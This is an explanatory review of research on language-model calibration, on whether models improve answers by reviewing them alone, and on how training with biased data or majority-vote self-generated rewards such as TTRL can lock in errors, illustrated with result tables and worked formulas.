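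Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested whether a model can predict which research mathematics problems it can solve. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving, estimate its chance for each, and then attempt them. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model solved nine of these, with proofs that a proof checker accepted.

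| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solutions expected | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 percent | 42 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–69 percent | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| 70–79 percent | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 80–89 percent | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 90–99 percent | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model predicted about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50 percent for every problem. Its estimates still helped to rank the problems. For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the chance that the model gave the solved one the higher estimate was 71 percent, counting ties as half. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many attempts will succeed.

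The design probably makes the model look more overconfident than it is. The model selected problems it predicted it would solve, and that selection tends to include problems whose difficulty it underestimated. Predicting success on an open problem is also harder than judging a finished answer.

Models can be overconfident about finished answers too, though the degree varies between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 percent confidence on average and was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary questions and mildly overconfident on a harder set in which the evidence was buried. Almost all of GPT-5.6-sol's confidence ratings were between 90 and 100 percent, so recalibration could correct its average confidence but would do little to show which answers were wrong.

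*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Some questions were about facts that the models had no way of finding out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models could recognise that they were guessing on these questions, even if they couldn't improve their guesses. They tended to state about 25 percent confidence, though their accuracy was often higher.

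A model may also contain better information about its errors than it reports. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of the probabilities they give to possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the models it tests carry a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right. This signal and the stated confidence lie along nearly perpendicular directions in the models' internal activations, so one can change with little effect on the other. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration. Finding such a signal normally requires answers already labelled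 right or wrong, which are outside input.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Part of the overconfidence arises in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the measure of the model's confidence, instead of asking the model how confident it was.

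Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models are trained. Suppose a model assigns 70 percent probability to its top answer on questions where that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. With two possible answers, its average log loss is 1.004 bits, and lowering its confidence to 60 percent would reduce the loss to 0.971. Training to predict text minimises this loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement. The model's calibration therefore comes from its training text, which serves as the labels, and the theory guarantees calibration only on questions similar to that text.

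The explanation also requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics problems, this condition failed and they became underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but they often gave it only slightly more frequently than the next most common answer.

Post-training often rewards a model for its answers rather than for how well it predicts text. Suppose one answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and another has a 40 percent chance. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, while one that always gives the first is right 60 percent of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, as sharpening does. Many of the post-trained models in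 the study were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of a model, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one trained further on preferences between answers.

### Asking the same question again

Differences between sampled answers can reveal a model's errors. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) compares an answer with further samples and treats disagreement as a sign of possible error. Semantic entropy (Kuhn et al., 2023) measures this disagreement by grouping answers by meaning and calculating −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The result is zero if all the answers have the same meaning, and rises as they spread across groups.

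| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did a little-known bridge open? | 1912 four times, 1914 three times, 1921 twice, 1908 once | 1.85 bits | Probably wrong |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney ten times | 0 bits | Wrong |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris ten times | 0 bits | Right |

Sampling exposes the first case, because at most four of the ten dates can be right. It can't distinguish the second case from the third, because a systematic error recurs when the model is asked again. Sharpening makes this worse, because it can turn varying answers into the same wrong answer every time.

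Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. In Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

The researchers then tested ways of detecting both kinds of mistake in four models, using science and trivia questions. The figures show how often each method rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

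| Method | Varying errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92 percent | 36–54 percent |
| The model judges whether its answer is true | 67–85 percent | 53–75 percent |
| A classifier reads the model's internal activity | 86–96 percent | 75–86 percent |
| The classifier's score combined with one from a second model | 89–98 percent | 81–93 percent |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly, can do worse than guessing at detecting consistent errors. The model gives the same wrong answer every time, while some of its correct answers vary. The classifiers do better, but they learned from answers labelled right or wrong, so their results don't show what a model could detect without outside input.

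The second model helps because different models often make different consistent errors. Of the questions on which one Qwen model was consistently wrong, a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent. But models still share more errors than they would by chance. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong stock-index value 3.3 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

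## Do language models improve their answers by reviewing them alone?

The simplest way to use a model's judgement of its own work is to ask it to check its answer and change it if necessary. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no feedback from tools, tests, people or other models.

### When a second look pays

A revision can repair a wrong answer or damage a right one. Let p be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate r is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer right, and the damage rate d is the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. One round of revision changes accuracy by

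(1 − p) × r − p × d

so it helps only if (1 − p) × r is greater than p × d. For a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy, the repair rate has to exceed the damage rate. At 80 percent it has to be more than four times the damage rate, and at 95 percent more than nineteen times, because few wrong answers remain to repair and there are many right ones to damage.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured these rates for open-weight models. Two of the results show how much starting accuracy matters.

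| Model and task | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4 percent | 35.0 percent | 19.1 percent | 43.0 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions about a text | 89.3 percent | 35.0 percent | 5.4 percent | 88.2 percent |

Both models corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy. Its initial accuracy was 89.3 percent, or about 8.4 right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it had to correct wrong answers at 8.4 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. It corrected them at only 6.4 times that rate. Across 29 models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

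The 2025 paper *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* extends the calculation to many rounds. It assumes that the repair rate r and the damage rate d stay constant, so accuracy approaches r/(r + d) wherever it starts. With a repair rate of 20 percent and a damage rate of 5 percent, the limit is 80 percent. A model that starts at 60 percent rises to 65 and then to about 69, while one that starts at 90 percent falls to 87.5 and then to about 86. In practice, the repair rate may drop after the first round because the model has already fixed the easiest errors.

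### Early gains that relied on the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the large gains from self-correction that several earlier papers had reported. Each model answered a question, criticised its answer, and then answered again. In one version, as in some of the earlier work, the researchers compared every answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

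| Model and task | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Stopping at the right answer makes the damage rate zero, so accuracy cannot fall. Even a program that switched to another option at random would improve under this rule. Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all four cases. GPT-4's figures come from only 200 questions per task, so its smaller losses may be due to chance. But GPT-3.5 lost about half its right answers on the common-sense questions.

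Huang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to choose a different one. Zhang's later results fit this explanation. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of the instruction to revise, keeping their first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, with a neutral instruction lowering it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers produced more additional errors than additional corrections.

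Some reported gains came from giving the model fuller instructions at the review stage. When Huang and colleagues reran a published self-correction method on a task that required text meeting certain constraints, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1. But the method's instructions for the review described the task more fully than its instructions for the first attempt. When the researchers put the fuller description at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8, and a review lowered the score to 75.1.

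A review also takes extra computation, which a model could instead use to answer the question several more times. Huang and colleagues compared nine responses produced in a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote among nine separate answers. On school mathematics, a single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time, the debate reached 83.0 percent, and the vote reached 88.2 percent. The debate apparently helped for the same reason as the vote, by combining several attempts.

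### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model that fails to correct an answer may be unable to find the mistake or unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple problems, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in 52.9 percent of cases.

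The researchers then gave a model the location of the mistake. Accuracy rose on all five kinds of problem, with little damage to answers that were already right. This is strong evidence that the models could fix errors they couldn't find, although the location was substantial outside input because it also revealed that there was a mistake to fix. Checking more thoroughly didn't solve the problem of finding mistakes. When the researchers made the models examine each step separately and at length, the models more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none.

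A model's own guess about where its error is can be worse than no guess. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), such guesses lowered GPT-3.5's repair rate from 26.8 to 15.5 percent and a Claude model's from 29.1 to 12.8 percent. The Claude model detected only 10.1 percent of its errors, so it must have repaired many by solving the problem again. A DeepSeek model had the highest initial accuracy, 94 percent, but the lowest repair rate, 16.7 percent. The errors that remain in a strong model are probably the harder ones.

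Very small models may be unable to explain their errors even when given the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the right answer. Each model wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then used the hint to try the question again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and longer hints tended to help less.

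A more structured procedure can improve the balance between corrections and new errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models classify an answer as right or wrong. If they classify it as wrong, they look for the faulty step and restart from there. They corrected 10.8 percent of their wrong answers and changed 3.9 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, the procedure raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 73 percent.

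### Whose mistake is it?

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui compared how models treat their own mistakes and other people's by putting identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One example gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

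Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. A model that reaches the right answer for 80 percent of errors in a user's message and 28 percent of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain many of the errors these models left uncorrected in their own replies.

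Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. Tsui traces this effect to the text used in post-training. In several collections of ordinary example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76 percent.

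However, every answer in these tests contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The models also hadn't made most of the errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Models may lack the knowledge to recognise many of the errors they missed, whoever seems to have made them.

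In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into solutions that models were still writing. Each model wrote the beginning of a solution, another model changed a detail, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered text. The table shows how often seven models solved school mathematics problems with and without the inserted errors.

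| Model | No inserted error | Inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 percent | 89.3 percent |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 percent | 66.4 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 percent | 43.1 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 percent | 41.8 percent |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 percent | 12.1 percent |
| Command R7B | 88.0 percent | 10.8 percent |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 percent | 9.3 percent |

R1 and QwQ are reasoning models. R1 recovered from nearly all the errors, while the three smallest models seldom did. Llama and Qwen recovered fairly often without special training in reasoning, which suggests that such training strengthens an ability large models already have.

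In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama flagged the contradiction with the question and changed the figure back. This kind of error is easier to find than a misunderstanding of the question, because the question still contains the correct figure. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors may have made recovery artificially easy.

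### Tasks where a model can check its answer

Some questions contain everything needed to test an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes logic puzzles that list conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", which a solution must all satisfy. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list, so the generation-verification gap should be large. The table gives results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on these puzzles and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with repair and damage rates calculated from the published outcomes.

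| Task | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.6 percent | 74 percent | 0 percent | 93.6 percent |
| Difficult reasoning questions | 35.0 percent | 20 percent | 38 percent | 34.5 percent |
| Expert-level questions | 11.0 percent | 12 percent | 77 percent | 13.5 percent |

On the puzzles, Claude Haiku corrected most of its errors and kept all its right answers. On the expert-level questions, it changed more than three quarters of its right answers, many of which were presumably guesses. Its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose, but a change that small could easily be due to chance.

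All five models in the study improved on the puzzles, and revision removed about two thirds of their errors on average. Gemini Pro, the strongest, went from 97 to 100 percent. Among the difficult reasoning questions, the gains were larger on tasks that two other language models had rated easier to verify. On tasks with no clear test of an answer, such as recommending a film, revision did little or reduced accuracy.

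Review can lower a model's accuracy even when answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a solution in seconds. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that four established methods of review lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at this game from 84.7 percent to between 17.4 and 64.3 percent. With the same methods, its average accuracy over five tasks fell from 69 percent to between 45 and 63 percent.

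Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model identify the important quantities, the rules and the type of problem before revising its answer, then use this description to write a new solution. This raised DeepSeek-R1's average to 72 percent and that of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, from 30 to 54 percent. But these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from correcting errors, because a model that described the task this way before its first attempt might do equally well, as happened when Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions to the start.

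Apparent corrections can also be changes in format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that a second pass raised the accuracy of a model called Hy3 on multiple-choice questions by 27.5 percentage points. On about half the questions, the scoring program couldn't read an answer in at least one of the model's two responses. On the rest, Hy3 never changed its answer, so the whole gain came from giving answers in a form the program could read.

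### Fixing the same program again and again

Programmers often leave a model to look for bugs, fix what it finds, and repeat until it finds no more. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied this process with short programs that people had submitted to coding competitions. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version worked. The models saw only the current program, without the test results or any record of earlier changes.

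The researchers had the model edit programs in two ways, either rewriting the whole program or fixing one bug at a time. The table shows the rates per round for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when it always chose its most probable output. The rates cover every round, so they can include programs that were correct at the start, then damaged and later repaired.

| Editing method | Program at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate |
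|---|---|---|---|
| One bug at a time | Correct | 6.2 percent | 29.3 percent |
| One bug at a time | Faulty | 2.3 percent | 26.1 percent |
| Whole program | Correct | 4.0 percent | 16.5 percent |
| Whole program | Faulty | 10.1 percent | 7.3 percent |

Only the last row shows more repair than damage. If the rates in the first row stayed constant, the share of correct programs would eventually fall from 100 percent to about 17 percent. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did more damage than repair in all four cases.

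In many runs, the model never settled on a final version. It would make a change, undo it in a later round, and then make it again, cycling endlessly through the same versions of the program. Some of these cycles included both working and broken versions. The cycles were longer and more common when the model fixed one bug at a time, possibly because each small edit created an inconsistency that the model then made another edit to remove.

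Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen that indicated whether the model had classified a program as buggy, whether or not the bug was real. Suppressing the pattern stopped the model from editing, which kept it from breaking any correct programs but also from repairing any faulty ones. Making a model less likely to flag bugs therefore doesn't make it better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

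These results probably don't apply directly to the best current systems. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers describe the setting as blind and without goals. A programmer who knows what a program is supposed to do is much more likely to notice when it is wrong. The cycles also depend on the model having no record of its earlier edits, so a system that keeps a history could avoid them.

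### Training models to correct themselves

One remedy is to train a separate program to decide when a revision is worthwhile. Zhang tested programs that used information such as a model's confidence in its first answer. For one Qwen model on yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0 percent. For a different Qwen model on causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and revising selectively produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The programs had to learn from answers already marked right or wrong.

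Another remedy is to train the model itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried having Gemini 1.5 Flash imitate its own successful corrections. They then developed SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries problems and receives rewards for good results. The table shows the outcomes on competition mathematics as percentages of all problems.

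| Training | First answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| The same, with examples of right answers left unchanged | 53.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 54.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

Training models to imitate corrections failed in two ways. A model trained only on successful corrections learned to change right answers too, and one trained on unchanged answers as well learned to change very little. In a related experiment, a model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it made as training changed it.

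SCoRe avoids the problem of old mistakes by training the model on errors it currently makes. The first stage rewards a right second answer while keeping the first answers close to the original model's, so that the model has something to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a progress bonus of α × (second score − first score), where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, a second answer that corrects an error gets 1 + 2 = 3 points. Keeping a right answer gets 1, leaving a wrong one gets 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one gets −2.

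Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The damage rate fell from 30 percent to about 2 percent, while the repair rate rose from about 10 percent to 14.5 percent. Self-correction also beat majority voting for the same amount of computation, which earlier methods had failed to do. A majority vote over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and revising each one raised it by 10.5 points.

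Reinforcement learning can also produce self-checking without rewarding it directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that received rewards for correct final answers and for following a simple format. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program checked the answers. Each solution's reward then counted relative to the rest of the group:

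advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 solutions follow the format and 4 of them are right. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes text more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. So if checking a step helps the model reach right answers, checking becomes more common, although nobody has shown the model how to do it.

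R1-Zero's solutions became much longer during training, and the model began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, though that increase reflects better reasoning in general as well as self-correction. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues first train a model on examples of self-checking and then strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning.

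SCoRe and DeepSeek both produced models that can correct themselves without outside input, but the models learned to do so from outside feedback. During training, SCoRe compared answers with the correct ones, and DeepSeek used known answers for mathematics and test cases for programs. The models don't need this feedback when they answer users, because it has already changed which steps they tend to check and how readily they abandon an answer.

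### What reasoning models do with the extra text

Reasoning models often keep working after they reach an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how useful this is, using 3,427 solutions from each of eight models. The study identified every possible final answer in each solution and compared each with the one before it. More than 90 percent of the passages after the first answer only confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. This extra work made up 17 to 48 percent of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

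Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions that contained either one possible answer or six. Training on the longer solutions made the models 4.05 points more accurate, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The extra reflections improved first answers, perhaps by showing the models several routes to the same answer, but barely improved the models' ability to change a wrong answer.

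The study doesn't measure corrections that a model makes before its first answer. These corrections may matter more, since R1 recovered from most of the errors that Silver and colleagues inserted partway through its reasoning. A finished solution already depends on one interpretation of the problem, and rereading the solution may not lead the model to revise that interpretation.

### Recent models in late 2026

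Current models check much of their work before answering, so a separate review may find few remaining errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that self-review improved Codex GPT-5.5's programs but made Claude Opus 4.7's worse. Codex took 38.5 seconds per task and seems to have left errors that it could catch on a second look, while Claude took 86.2 seconds and had probably caught most such errors already. Claude's review sometimes broke a working program, in one case by changing how the program handled an optional digit. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a second pass slightly lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2, from 84.2 to 83.1 percent, and of GPT-5-mini, from 96.8 to 96.4 percent.

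Reviews have a larger effect on tasks where first answers are often wrong. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can judge when an error in a computer simulation undermines a recommendation based on it. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests decisions at turning points in research projects. During a review, models can reread the project files but aren't told whether they were right. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) includes tests in which models describe planning problems in a formal language. The table shows how many errors reviews removed and added.

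| Task | Models | Errors repaired | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging simulation errors | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 10 |
| Judging simulation errors | GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 15 |
| Research decisions, first review | Five recent models | 422 | 302 |
| Research decisions, second review | The same five | 264 | 305 |
| Formal planning descriptions | Several models | 159 | 254 |

On the research decisions, average accuracy rose from 39.2 to 44.0 percent after the first review and fell to 42.3 percent after the second. These figures imply that the first review corrected about 28 percent of the wrong answers and made about 31 percent of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose only because most of the first answers were wrong. In the second review, the correction rate fell to about 19 percent, as we would expect if the first review had already fixed the easier errors, while about 28 percent of the right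 answers still became wrong.

In one of these cases, Claude Opus undid its own correction. It had to choose between two plans and first chose the wrong one, which called for a larger model. On review, it questioned the program that had produced the scores and switched to the right plan. On a second review, it switched back, relying on a claim that the project's own code contradicted.

The newest models in *SIRIS*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, needed correction in the other direction. They were already good at rejecting unsound recommendations but had also rejected some sound ones, and they improved on review mainly by accepting these. Twelve of the thirteen models in the study became more balanced between accepting and rejecting, but this didn't always make their judgements much more accurate, as GPT-5.6 Terra's result shows.

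A model's success also depends on whether the material it reviews shows what is wrong. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports how well coding models repaired violations of a project's rules. Working alone, the models repaired violations that were visible in the code in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. They repaired violations that depended on the project's wider architecture in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs, but in 35 to 45 when given outside findings about the violations.

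## What happens when a learner trains on a biased or self-made signal?

SCoRe and R1-Zero learned to correct themselves because their training compared their answers with known ones. When known answers are unavailable, as they often are, a learner may train on data with a hidden bias or on a signal it produces itself, such as its most common answer to a question. Training on a bad signal affects every answer the learner gives afterwards, whereas a bad review spoils only one.

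### A fixed bias in the data

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues reversed the link between X-ray view and diagnosis, and the X-ray program's accuracy fell from 97.9 percent to about 40 percent. A program that used only the view would have got all the reversed images wrong, and one that used only the heart would have been about as accurate as before. This program probably used both and gave more weight to the view.

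The researchers also taught a false rule to a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on school mathematics problems and multiplied the final answer by 1.25 in the 40 percent that involved percentages, fractions or ratios.

| Training steps with false answers | Training loss | Accuracy on affected problems | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67 percent | 77 percent |
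| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11 percent | 75 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6 percent | 70 percent |

A model predictably learns the patterns in its training data. The loss fell by 97 percent, so a developer who watched only the loss would have wrongly concluded that training was going well.

In another version, the model's own answers helped decide what it learned next. After training the model on the false answers for 200 steps, the researchers had it answer the affected training questions every 500 steps. Each time, for about a fifth of the questions, they checked whether its answer was close to the true or the false one, and trained the model further on whichever it was close to. Accuracy on the affected test problems fell from 31 to 13 percent over the next 1,500 steps.

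### Errors that cancel and errors that agree

Some faults in the training signal do little harm. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object, and it recognised about 90 percent of ordinary car pictures. They then interfered with the car pictures in several ways. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy on ordinary car pictures after 10 to 50 further passes through the data.

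| Change to the car pictures in training | Accuracy on ordinary car pictures |
|---|---|
| Random visual noise | 90–93 percent |
| Wrong labels for a random half | 92–94 percent |
| A faint square in one corner, with correct labels | 58–78 percent |
| Labels changed according to the model's own guesses | 23–50 percent |

Random wrong labels are presumably spread over nine other kinds of object, so "car" remains by far the most common label for a car. In the last row, half the labels were the model's strongest wrong guess, which was its actual answer whenever it made a mistake. These wrong labels tended to agree, so they could outweigh the right ones. The faint square did harm without any wrong labels, because the classifier came to rely on a mark that ordinary pictures lack.

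In an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, researchers reversed the sign of a random share p of the robot's advantages, which measure how much better each action turned out than expected. On average, the robot then received 1 − 2p times the true signal. The signal therefore shrank to 0.4 times its true value when p was 30 percent, vanished at 50 percent and reversed to −0.4 times at 70 percent. After a million steps, the robot's true score had fallen by 21, 84 and 98 percent, respectively. A walking robot lost none of its score at 30 percent, but also lost 98 percent at 70 percent.

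### Why training settles on the wrong point

Zhang and colleagues explain the lasting errors with a minimal model. A learner adjusts a number θ step by step to reduce an error L(θ), but a constant bias b distorts the slope it follows:

new θ = θ − η × (L′(θ) + b)

Here L′ is the true slope and η is the step size. For the 70 kg person on the scale that reads 2 kg too high, if L(θ) = (θ − 70)²/2, the true slope is θ − 70 and the scale adds a bias of −2. A learner that starts at 60 kg with η = 0.1 moves to 61.2 kg, and each further step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 72 kg. After 50 steps it is at 71.9 kg and barely moving.

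For any smooth, bowl-shaped L and a suitable step size, the learner provably converges to the point where L′(θ) = −b, which is not the true minimum unless b is zero. Real networks have much more complicated error surfaces, so the proof shows only that stable training can end in the wrong place. Shrinking updates and a steady loss therefore don't prove that the learner is correct.

### Votes as rewards

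A model can also supply its own training signal. In test-time reinforcement learning, it trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the following procedure:

1. The model answers each question 64 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
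4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats.

The only outside input is the unlabelled questions. Suppose there are 100. On 70, the model is right 60 percent of the time. On the other 30, it is right 40 percent of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 percent. The table shows what happens if the vote always picks the model's most common answer and each round of training doubles the odds that the model gives that answer.

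| Rounds | Right answer, 70 questions | Right answer, 30 questions | Leading wrong answer, 30 questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 percent | 40 percent | 45 percent | 54 percent |
| 1 | 75 percent | 28 percent | 62 percent | 61 percent |
| 3 | 92 percent | 10 percent | 87 percent | 68 percent |
| 5 | 98 percent | 3 percent | 96 percent | 69 percent |
| 10 | 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent | 70 percent |

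Accuracy rises by 16 percentage points, but the 30 errors become permanent because the model almost never produces the right answers to those questions again. This is sharpening applied to final answers. It also hides the errors, because the model is now equally consistent on all 100 questions.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that this kind of training converges on the initial majority answer, provided that answer stays the majority and each update makes it more likely.

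Taking more samples per vote doesn't help with the 30 questions. In this example, the wrong answer beats the right one in about two thirds of votes with 64 samples and about 96 percent of votes with 1,000. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, the chance of sampling error, where the vote misses the model's most likely answer, shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, the model generally can't discover this without outside supervision. The paper's training method therefore targets only sampling error, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is close.

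### Gains beyond the first vote

The measured gains are large. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after Zuo and colleagues trained it separately on each set of questions.

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition | 12.9 percent | 40.2 percent |
| AMC, an easier competition | 35.6 percent | 68.1 percent |
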